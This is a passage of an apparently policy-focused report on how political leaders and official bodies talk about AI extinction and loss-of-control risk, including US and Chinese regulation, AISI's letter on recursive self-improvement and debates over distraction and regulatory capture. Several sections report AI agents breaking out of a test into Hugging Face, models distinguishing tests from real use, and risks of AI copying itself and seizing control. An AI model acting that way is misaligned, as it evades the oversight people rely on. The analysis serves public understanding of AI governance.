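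Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that neither Trump nor Guterres had helped. He said Trump had turned the subject into a non-issue and Guterres into a science-fiction film, when the useful debate was about which mechanisms would keep powerful systems under control. This is a little unfair to Guterres, who also asked countries to share information on safety risks.

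Trump did not rule out federal action. He said AI needed care and that the government had already used the Justice Department on "this very subject", though he did not explain how. He said law enforcement would "rein things in if we have to", but a few sentences later he promised to "encourage it, not rein it in". *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, includes his remark about the Justice Department but omits the one about killer robots.

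He also announced that federal documents would call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Days earlier he had asked his social media followers to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence. Researchers already use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, and the argument about extinction depends largely on whether anyone can control it. If officials adopt the president's usage, a federal paper on the risks of super intelligence could be about any kind of AI, including customer-service chatbots.

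| Date in 2026 | What Trump or his government said or did | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Agreed there should be a kill switch for AI agents | Hacking of banks |
| 21 May | Cancelled the order on frontier models | Lead over China |
| 2 June | Signed a milder order | Cybersecurity and American leadership |
| 12 June | Forced Anthropic to withdraw two models | National security |
| 29 July | Said he was "looking at controls" | Escape of OpenAI's models, weighed against China |
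| 22 September | Rejected global control of AI | Growth and lead over China |

Loss of control comes up only in the reason given for the July remark, and no public measure followed the remark. Trump brings up China whenever he explains why he wants to do less, and hacking comes up when his government does more.

### Xi and human control

Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, at a forum on China's overseas infrastructure programme. In it, the Chinese government asked developers to make AI more predictable and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also asked for testing based on levels of risk, joint action against terrorists who misuse AI, and talks at the UN about an international body. Much of the rest was aimed at Washington, which had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China.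 The Chinese government opposed exclusive groups and "technological monopolies" that keep other countries from developing AI.

The official phrase ever since has been "always under human control", which is grade 4. Xi went a little further in April 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership. He said AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for systems to monitor them, give early warning and respond to emergencies. These remarks are also grade 4. Later that year he promoted a World AI Cooperation Organisation, mainly as a way to share the technology with poorer countries. China hoped to host it in Shanghai.

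Xi does not seem to have mentioned extinction in any published speech, or described AI escaping human control as something that could happen. Chinese officials have been more explicit. The government signed the Bletchley Declaration, which says AI could cause "catastrophic" harm, and in September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework that listed the risk of AI gathering resources, copying itself and trying to take control from people. This was more explicit than most of what Western leaders said in 2024, but the framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

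It is hard to know what Xi himself thinks. Many people work on Chinese leaders' speeches, which rarely contain a striking phrase by accident, so Xi's silence on extinction is weaker evidence of his beliefs than Trump's mockery is of Trump's.

### What Chinese rules require

Trump's claim that China has virtually no controls on AI is wrong about Chinese law in general. Chinese developers have had binding duties since August 2023, when the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services came into force.

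1. It must use training data from lawful sources and respect copyright and personal privacy.
2. It tests the chatbot. Under a standard issued in February 2024, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought to refuse.
3. It sends its security assessment to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and waits to be registered. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.
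4. After launch, it has to label what the AI produces. If the chatbot generates something illegal, the company must remove it, correct the model and report the matter.

This is much closer to a licence than anything in the American order, and the James Madison Institute is right that the Chinese government can veto AI products. But the content of the test is weak on extinction risk. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with attacks on "core socialist values" and the political system, followed by discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights. A chatbot that criticised the party would fail, but one that could plan a cyberattack on its own might pass if it gave acceptable answers to the test questions.

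The Measures also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that trains a very capable model and uses it only internally has no duties under them, though most accounts of loss of control begin inside the company. California's SB 53 is much less strict in other ways, but it makes large developers report on the risks of internal use. Trump was therefore partly right, because China regulates chatbots strictly but its binding rules barely address the danger that prompted the reporter's question.

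### The talks between the two countries

Biden and Xi made the clearest written agreement on AI when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The two presidents had agreed a year earlier to hold talks on AI, and their officials had met once, in Geneva in May 2024.

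The commitment is short and covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It includes no way to check whether either side has put software in its chain of command, and neither government described it as a step against extinction. But an AI system that could launch nuclear weapons is one of the more direct ways software could cause a catastrophe, and the two countries with the most advanced AI have said in the same words that they don't want one.

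Trump met Xi in May 2026, taking technology executives with him, and cancelled his order on AI the following week. After another meeting in September, the American side announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The Axios headline was *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, so at least Trump's own officials were using his new name. The channel could be useful if AI agents from one country attacked systems in the other, because the governments could tell each other that nobody had ordered the attack.

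The two presidents talked about AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes two rather different accounts of the talks. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account used the familiar wording that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

Bessent reported more specifically that the leaders had agreed people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That would extend the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to all of warfare. But Voice of America (2026), the American government's broadcaster, found in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the agreement appeared in none of the written statements released after the talks. It is difficult to hold anybody to a promise known only from one finance minister's account.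 As Bessent described it, the agreement also did not define how much a person must do to take part in a decision that a machine makes in seconds. The Pentagon was meanwhile setting up a command for autonomous warfare.

The two presidents have agreed to less in writing than their meetings suggest. The 2024 text is narrow, but both governments published it. The 2026 version is much broader, but it rests on what each side says it heard. Trump told the UN in September that he rejected global control, and two months later he was discussing guardrails with China, the one country that could make global control work. He may see a bargain with Xi as different from a scheme run by the UN.

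### Strong measures without the argument

Trump's case shows that a government can stop the release of a powerful model while its leader laughs at the argument that AI could cause human extinction. The threat of hacking was reason enough, and officials could see it in test results, explain it to bankers, and act on it under laws written for other purposes.

The extinction argument may still have influenced policy indirectly. In April, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both published evidence of Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and both run such tests partly because some of their founders worried about losing control of AI. Anthropic's announcement gave Bessent reason to call in the banks whether or not he shared that worry. Nobody has published the internal papers that would show how far these tests influenced the June order, so the link is plausible but unconfirmed.

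The reason for a measure also affects how long it lasts and which problems it detects. Anthropic's models were back within three weeks, which makes sense if the government wanted time to protect vulnerable systems. A government worried about models that hide their intentions would have wanted to know other things before letting them return, such as whether they behave differently when they think nobody is watching.

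China's regulator already tests chatbots before release, but the tests do not cover deception or self-copying. It could add questions about these by revising a standard, and could extend the rules to internal use with an amendment. Britain's prime minister has given a much stronger warning than Xi, but he would need a new act of Parliament to create a comparable procedure.

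## Which scientists and documents do leaders cite?

In 2023, leaders who spoke of extinction from AI relied on an open letter and on what AI companies told them. By late 2026 they were citing official reports and real incidents, although they still listened to the company heads. Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November 2026 that his warning came from a letter by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and from his own talks with the laboratories. These newer sources contain far more evidence than the one-sentence CAIS statement on extinction, but they overlap heavily because the same few scientists, companies and officials contributed to most of them.

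### Who cited what

| Speaker | Date | Source named | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 1 June 2023 | Eight AI scientists he had met | Scientists, in private |
| António Guterres | 18 July 2023 | AI's creators | Developers |
| Ursula von der Leyen | 13 September 2023 | CAIS statement | Open letter |
| Benjamin Netanyahu | 22 September 2023 | Nobody | None |
| Rishi Sunak | 26 October 2023 | CAIS statement, the biggest developers, his government's own analysis | Open letter, companies, official report |
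| The Vatican, with Pope Francis's approval | January 2025 | Some AI researchers | Scientists, unnamed |
| Signatories of the Call for Control, including von der Leyen | 21 September 2026 | Break-ins by AI systems; leading scientists and executives | Incidents, scientists and companies |
| Guterres | 22 September 2026 | UN scientific panel, according to the Associated Press | Official report |
| Burnham | 30 November 2026 | AISI's letter, the heads of the laboratories, figures on cyberattacks | Official report, companies, incidents |

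The nine entries suggest that leaders are quoting open letters less often, though nine is too few to prove a trend. Two of the five speakers in 2023 quoted the CAIS statement. None of the speakers in 2026 seems to have quoted an open letter, although they had several to choose from, including the one from AI company employees in July.

Guterres and von der Leyen are the most useful cases because they spoke in both 2023 and 2026. In 2023 Guterres repeated what AI's creators had told the world, and in 2026 he had a UN panel to cite. Von der Leyen read out the CAIS statement in 2023, and in 2026 she signed a text that began with the summer's break-ins. Leaders were already citing company heads in 2023, when Sunak and Guterres both appealed to the developers' testimony.

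There were hardly any official reports for leaders to cite in the autumn of 2023, which partly explains their choice of sources. Sunak proposed an expert panel to fill that gap.

### The International AI Safety Report

The panel's work became the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio has chaired since the Bletchley governments commissioned it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

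A team of researchers reviews the published science and drafts the AI report. Advisers nominated by governments comment on the drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. By contrast, governments approve the summary of each UN climate panel report line by line. Ministers can't remove phrases from the AI report, but they haven't agreed to it either. The writers make no policy recommendations.

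The 2026 International AI Safety Report defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. According to the report, the systems of the day were not capable enough to cause this, but were improving at relevant skills such as working for long periods without help. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, which makes tests less reliable. Experts still disagreed widely about how likely the worst outcomes were. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house, similarly wrote that experts had identified theoretical routes to loss of control, but that its likelihood and impact were uncertain.

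The second edition came out five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its assessment of current systems does not reflect the breach.

None of the leaders in the table cited the report, even though governments had asked for it partly so that leaders could. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, did cite it in his 2025 letter about AISI's new name. A long, balanced review is more useful to a minister explaining a policy than to a prime minister trying to get attention in a few sentences. The report's first two editions also came out when leaders mostly wanted to talk about investment.

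### The UN panel's brief

The 40 members of the UN's scientific panel serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The panel can publish short briefs as well as an annual report, and on 21 September 2026 it published a brief about AI agents, misalignment and the Hugging Face breach. The brief was marked as an advance, unedited version, presumably because the panel wanted it out before leaders began to speak the next day.

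The International AI Safety Report covers hundreds of studies, while the brief is mainly about one event. The brief is easier to cite because a leader can describe what happened. It is also weaker evidence about the future, since a single breach can show that agents can escape from a test, but not how often they will or whether later escapes will be worse. Borenstein summarised the panel's conclusion for the Associated Press as "a slight but real potential of catastrophic and irreversible harm".

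He described Guterres as addressing the General Assembly "armed with" the brief. Guterres's call for responsible pacing fits the panel's findings, but his warning about killer robots did not come from them. He had been giving that warning for years, and the Hugging Face breach did not involve weapons.

### AISI's letter to Burnham

On Sunday 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter about recursive self-improvement. Downing Street published it the next day (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

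The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains how AI can speed up its own development. Agents already write code, repair research software and run experiments, and on some projects they propose ideas and test them. Better agents do more of this work, which produces better agents. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. If agents took over those jobs too, models could improve faster than anyone could test them or develop safeguards.

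The directors had three kinds of evidence. Some came from the companies, and ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on a German blog, lists the main figures:

- OpenAI reported that each of its researchers directs, on average, nearly six eight-hour days of agent work for every day of their own. At the start of the year it was half a day, so the amount has grown almost twelvefold. Agents complete nearly half of these research tasks without help.
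- Anthropic reported that AI leads 26% of its research and development while people supervise. In February the share was below 1%.
- About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, far too many for its staff to watch individually.

These figures show how much work researchers hand over to agents, not how much the work is worth. An agent could spend six days on experiments that a good researcher would have skipped.

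Evidence also came from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It estimated that Anthropic's models had recently made about two years of progress in one, and that AI's help with writing code explained 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that METR attached "substantial uncertainty" to the estimate. He adds that Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and a claim that its models are speeding up its own research could attract investors.

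AISI's own tests are the third kind. The institute had found that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the doubling time had dropped below five months by February 2026, and that later models were improving faster still. Doubling every eight months makes tasks nearly three times as long in a year, while doubling every five months makes them more than five times as long. This is the strongest of the three kinds because AISI's staff ran the tests, though it concerns hacking and not AI research.

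### What happened to "highly uncertain"

The directors used the phrase "highly uncertain" twice in the passages that Burnham read out. They applied it to how far AI would go in building AI, including whether it could ever do so without people, and to their main conclusion, that capabilities could outrun the ability to control them. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister read both passages, including the hedges, but the press release his office issued that afternoon contains neither.

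| Point | AISI's letter | Burnham to MPs | Press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far AI will go in building AI | "highly uncertain" | Read out in full | Left out |
| Whether AI that improves itself is near | Not claimed in the passages he read | It "would appear" to have come "a lot closer" | It "looks like we could be approaching" it |
| Whether control will keep up | "We believe, though remain highly uncertain", that it might not | Read out in full | "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point" |

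Burnham was therefore more careful in person than his office was in writing. The Prime Minister's Office kept some weaker hedges, such as "looks like" and "could", but the quotation it gave reporters was the one about the tipping point. The original claim was "We think this might happen, and we are very unsure", but the quotation described something already under way.

After the first passage, Burnham added his own remark that the prospect of self-improving AI had come a lot closer in recent months. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes those words to the letter, but in the transcript they are his. Readers therefore saw a judgement that the directors had hedged presented as a firmer finding from government scientists.

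Reuters picked out an important sentence that was in neither passage. The directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be good enough for much more capable systems. They didn't need to hedge this, because it describes what nobody has yet shown. This lack of evidence is also a better argument for Burnham's four principles than the tipping point, because it would hold even if progress slowed.

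AISI staff also wrote in their primer that there were reasons why progress "could slow down as well as speed up", and Burnham's office left this out too.

### Advisers in private, witnesses in public

Geoffrey Hinton's main role has been to speak publicly about the risk, from his departure from Google in 2023 to his warning to American senators in September 2026. None of the speakers in the table named him, but leaders benefit from his reputation without having to do so.

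Bengio advised the taskforce that became AISI, signed the CAIS statement, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so a leader who cites two or three of these sources is partly citing the same person. Dozens of other scientists worked on the report and the panel and could have objected, so the documents are not his personal opinion. But if Bengio has a blind spot, several of the official sources may share it.

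Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis have gone furthest in combining the two roles. Sunak recalled in The Star that when he met them in May 2023, they warned him of profound effects on government, jobs and national security. Burnham telephoned Amodei and Hassabis on 28 November 2026, two days before he appeared before a committee of MPs, and planned to speak to Altman in the following days. He told the committee that even people in the laboratories were becoming worried and thought that governments needed to step in.

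Nobody outside those calls can check what the company heads said or how sure they were, but their public statements are easier to weigh. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs on 13 October about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally questioned AISI and senior officials. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, could also press Burnham in public about the evidence that Anthropic had redacted.

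Leaders do not always repeat scientists' estimates of extinction risk. In September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could threaten humanity's survival within ten years, though he thought the risk from present models was low. The Labour politician Darren Jones cited him in a letter asking Burnham to work for a treaty, according to Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*. When the subject came up in the Commons, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", as AJ Bell reported. Two months later he spoke much more openly about the letter from AISI's directors, though the passages he read gave no such figure.

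### Do leaders cite sceptics?

Leaders hardly ever cite scientists by name. Sunak said that some experts thought the extreme risk would never materialise, but did not name them. JD Vance and Narendra Modi set aside the argument about extinction risk in Paris without citing a scientist. Trump, who rejected it most loudly, cited nobody who had studied the question and attacked the people giving the warning.

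Sceptics have influence in other ways. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and thinks fears of extinction are misplaced, sat on the commission that advised the French government on AI in 2023 and 2024. France then hosted the summit where safety became a lower priority. It is hard to say how much LeCun contributed to this, since France also had an AI industry to promote.

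Leaders who want to do less about AI safety have little need to cite sceptical scientists, because they can argue from jobs, growth and competition with China. Those asking for restrictions have to explain a danger that voters cannot see, so they rely on scientists' authority. The public therefore hears much more often from experts who warn of the danger than from sceptical ones, though not because anyone has answered the sceptics.

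### Is AISI's letter independent evidence?

Three company heads warned Sunak about AI before he announced AISI. Three years later, the institute's directors wrote to Burnham, using figures from two of those companies alongside their own tests. Burnham read from the letter, called AISI "a global asset" and credited Sunak with setting it up. Sunak's speech did not create the institute, but the concern behind the speech shaped what the institute studies, and its findings later supported Burnham's warning as prime minister.

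Some of the people involved have also advised prime ministers. Henry de Zoete, who signed the letter, had advised Sunak on AI in 2023. Jade Leung was Keir Starmer's AI adviser while she was AISI's chief technology officer, as the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* shows. AISI is also part of the government it advises, and ministers decide its budget. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, but it is unclear whether he had also asked the directors to write it.

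The letter may still be right. A government that sets up a flood agency after hearing warnings about floods can later act on the agency's river measurements without reasoning in a circle, as long as the agency could have reported that the water was low.

A rough calculation shows why overlap between reports matters. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is on course to escape control, and that each new report is three times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. The odds start at 1 to 9, and the first report raises them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A second independent report raises the probability to 50%, and a third to 75%. If the second and third only repeat the first, the minister should stay at 25%, however official they look.

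The evidence behind the letter falls between these cases. AISI's hacking tests count as new evidence, because its staff could have found that progress was slowing, and the result does not depend on why the institute exists. The companies' figures are closer to repetition, since Burnham heard from Amodei by telephone on Saturday and read Anthropic's numbers in the letter on Sunday. METR's estimate is a partial check on Anthropic's data. The breach of Hugging Face is evidence from outside this group, because Hugging Face saw it happen and had no reason to invent it.

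The directors' main conclusion, that control may fall behind, is a judgement about all of this, not a measurement. The views of AISI's founders could matter most here. The directors also wrote "highly uncertain" here, which is a reason to trust them and a reason for anyone quoting them to include those words.

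## Did talk of extinction displace other action?

Talk of extinction probably didn't displace much other action, although nobody has measured this well inside governments. Critics say the leaders who spoke of extinction distracted people from the harms AI already does, issued declarations when they should have passed laws, and helped the companies that gave them the warning. Experiments on the public provide evidence against the claim of distraction, and both Britain and the European Union passed laws on more immediate dangers in the months after their leaders quoted the CAIS statement. The companies did gain influence, and Anthropic later hired Rishi Sunak, but there is little sign so far that the warnings have protected them from competitors.

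### The case for present harms

In June 2023, soon after the CAIS statement, the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article written partly in reply, says they called stories about existential risk fearmongering. A week later *The Washington Post* published a piece calling the danger purely hypothetical. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, prominent critics of the industry, argued in *Scientific American* for a focus on real harm over "end-of-humanity hype". These critics worried about biased decisions, fraud, sexual deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs.

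The claim that warnings of extinction displaced other action assumes that the warnings increase hype and investment, or make certain people more prominent, and that this leaves less attention for present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. ChatGPT may have attracted the investment, which may then have prompted the warnings. Even if the warnings did attract investment, a bigger industry does not necessarily do less about its harms, and companies have reason to address harms that damage their brands.

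The complaint is more persuasive when it is about resources, because they are limited. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that also takes long-term risks seriously, says in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that the movements most concerned with those risks "receive outsized resources" because their ideas suit Silicon Valley. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries' fear of extinction attracts investment at the expense of poorer countries, where harms such as misinformation in Kenya are already happening. When leaders dropped the subject in Paris in 2025, Brookings called this "all to the good", partly because money was getting tighter.

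### Kamala Harris in London

Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, made the best-known political version of the critics' case on 1 November 2023, in a speech at the American embassy in London as Sunak's summit opened at Bletchley Park. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she named two dangers to humanity as a whole, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both are examples of misuse, and she did not mention losing control of AI.

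She then suggested that other harms were existential too. Besides the old man who lost his health insurance, she described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She also said that a flood of disinformation could be existential for democracy.

Harris used "existential" to mean both the end of humanity and the ruin of one person's life. In the second sense nearly any serious harm is existential, so the word no longer helps a government decide what to deal with first. But she wanted "AI safety" to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk" and said that governments must manage all of it; she was not trying to rank the dangers.

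Besides the American safety institute, Harris announced in the speech a programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals and tools to help people recognise AI-generated content. Ten foundations had promised $200 million for work on subjects such as workers' rights, discrimination and transparency. That was more than the £100 million Sunak's government had given its taskforce, though the foundations' money was private and covered a wider field. Harris also called for legislation, arguing that some companies would otherwise put profit ahead of their customers.

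Harris barely mentioned the British summit, according to a Reuters report carried by RNZ (2023). A source in Britain's technology department said it was "not necessarily a bad thing" that the Americans had announced so much at once, but that the hosts would prefer guests not to leave early. So a summit called to discuss extreme risks gave Harris a bigger audience for present ones, the opposite of what the critics feared.

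### Experiments on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk draws people's attention away from the harms AI is already causing. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

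Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be.

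The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines. The last column is the probability of seeing a difference this large by chance, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
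| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction, by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the scale's range. The headlines did not consistently make people less worried about present harms, which participants rated as more likely than extinction whatever they had read.

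By contrast, the May result on impact would support the critics on its own, though it narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance. But the larger June experiment did not replicate it, and Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would reach the cut-off by chance before correction, even if the headlines had no effect. The article's title is still a little too confident, because failing to find a consistent distraction is weaker than showing there is none.

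The experiments can't settle the question for governments. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, while ministers hear the same warnings from advisers for years. Participants can also rate both dangers higher without giving anything up, but a minister with room for one technology bill in a parliamentary session has to choose, as does a department with twenty officials who understand AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals, and their bearing on agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

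If talk of extinction had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have received more attention in 2024 and 2025, after leaders stopped talking about extinction. This is a rough test, and the record is mixed. In Britain, the AI Security Institute dropped its work on bias but gained a team on criminal misuse. In the United States, Donald Trump cancelled Joe Biden's order on AI, whose stated reasons included fraud, discrimination and lost jobs, but Congress passed the Take It Down Act against sexual deepfakes in 2025. On the whole, government action on both extinction risk and present harms seems to have risen and fallen with willingness to regulate AI. Nobody seems to have published the figures that would test this properly, such as how many officials or how much grant money each subject had before and after 2023.

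### Declarations and laws

British ministers chose to rely on existing regulators months before Sunak quoted the CAIS statement, so the timing doesn't fit the charge that declarations took the place of laws. That charge is easiest to make about Britain because it hosted the Bletchley summit and still has no AI act.

Parliament also legislated on more immediate harms. The Online Safety Act makes online platforms deal with illegal content and makes it a crime to share fake intimate images without consent. It became law on 26 October 2023, the day Sunak spoke at the Royal Society. In May 2024 Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act, which sets safety rules for self-driving cars, and a competition law that gave regulators new powers over the largest technology companies. These laws address several of the dangers that critics said Parliament would neglect, but none covers the training of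 frontier models, where Sunak had described the worst danger.

In early 2024, a House of Lords committee called fears that AI threatened human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. It also said that nobody could rule out a catastrophe and that there were no good early-warning signs of one.

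The effect on officials' time is harder to judge. Sunak's staff had about five months to organise the summit, and some of them might otherwise have worked on a bill. But ministers had not asked for a bill, so it is difficult to say that the summit displaced one.

In the European Union, negotiators agreed the AI Act three months after Ursula von der Leyen quoted the CAIS statement. Plans to deal with present harms were set back later, when she was talking about investment. In February 2025 the Commission dropped a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. That November it proposed to delay the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, by up to 16 months, while the duties on the most powerful models stayed in force. The Commission's reasons were costs to business and technical standards that were not ready, although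 a critic could call this displacement because the proposal would delay the rules for present harms but not those for extreme risks.

The United States is a useful comparison because its president mocks the extinction argument. On 29 September 2026, a week after he mocked it at the UN, the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Dario Amodei first called for a slower pace. A government can evidently settle for voluntary promises even when its leader dismisses talk of extinction.

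The criticism that talk of extinction displaced other action fits Andy Burnham better than Sunak, since Burnham has put international principles ahead of a British bill. But his declaration will have replaced legislation only if no bill follows.

### Donors and advisers

The suspicion that the warnings serve the companies goes back to 2023. That October, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, for which Joseph Carlsmith wrote his version of the extinction argument, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit. Politico was concerned that a network pushing policymakers to put an AI apocalypse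 first might crowd out other worries and benefit the big companies it had ties to. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for *Fortune*, described the influence as covert.

The Horizon Institute, which placed fellows in government offices, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Another new group, the AI Policy Institute, started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Its founder said its main concern was superintelligence, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*.

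These reports show that donors who took the extinction argument seriously had paid for access to people who write laws, but not that the fellows changed a decision. Congress passed no law on frontier models, and Biden gave other reasons for most of his order. The fellows were in Washington, while the leaders who quoted the word "extinction" were in Strasbourg and London. The closer parallel in Britain was Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, who had invested in Anthropic.

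### Sunak's post at Anthropic

In 2025 Sunak asked the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vetted former ministers' jobs, about becoming a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. The committee did not object, but it set conditions in its reply, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025). Sunak must never use privileged information from his time in office. Three other conditions ran until July 2026, two years after he left office:

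- He could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, or start any contact with it on the company's behalf.
- He could not advise the company on bids or contracts involving the government.
- He had to limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid anything that conflicted with his decisions as prime minister.

Sunak said that he would give the fee to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had set up, and that his experience in finance and technology suited him to the work.

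The committee did not think anyone could reasonably see the job as a reward. Sunak had met Anthropic once, in a group, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. But the committee said some of his policies could be seen as benefiting a company like Anthropic. It thought there was a reasonable concern that the appointment might appear to give the company unfair influence at a time of intense lobbying over AI regulation.

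The committee was relying on what Sunak and the Cabinet Office told it. The single meeting, in May 2023, was also more important than it sounds, because Sunak himself traces the safety institute to it. Still, nothing suggests that he quoted the CAIS statement with a job in mind. He took the post nearly two years later, after losing an election, and Anthropic got no favourable law from his government. But his appointment and Matt Clifford's job lobbying for the same company do show that Anthropic values people who made Britain's policy on AI risk. The public can fairly ask who benefits, even if neither man did anything improper.

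### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, uses the phrase for a company that asks for rules its smaller rivals can't afford. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the charge against the plan that Amodei published on 30 November 2026.

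Sacks's economic argument is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small developers. Suppose that audits and risk assessments cost every developer $20 million a year. Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was about $65 billion in the summer of 2026, would pay 0.03% of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would pay 40%. Sacks added that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses are starting to use.

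Amodei answers that the small companies would not have to pay. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports his claim that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or cover only the most advanced models. With an exemption below $500 million in revenue, as in California's strictest requirements, the start-up in the example would pay nothing. The drawback, as in California, is that small developers of dangerous models would also be exempt.

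Other parts of Amodei's plan also fit badly with regulatory capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. An incumbent seeking rules for its own benefit would probably ask for a single weak national standard and protection from lawsuits. The big companies have not acted together either. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to back California's SB 53.

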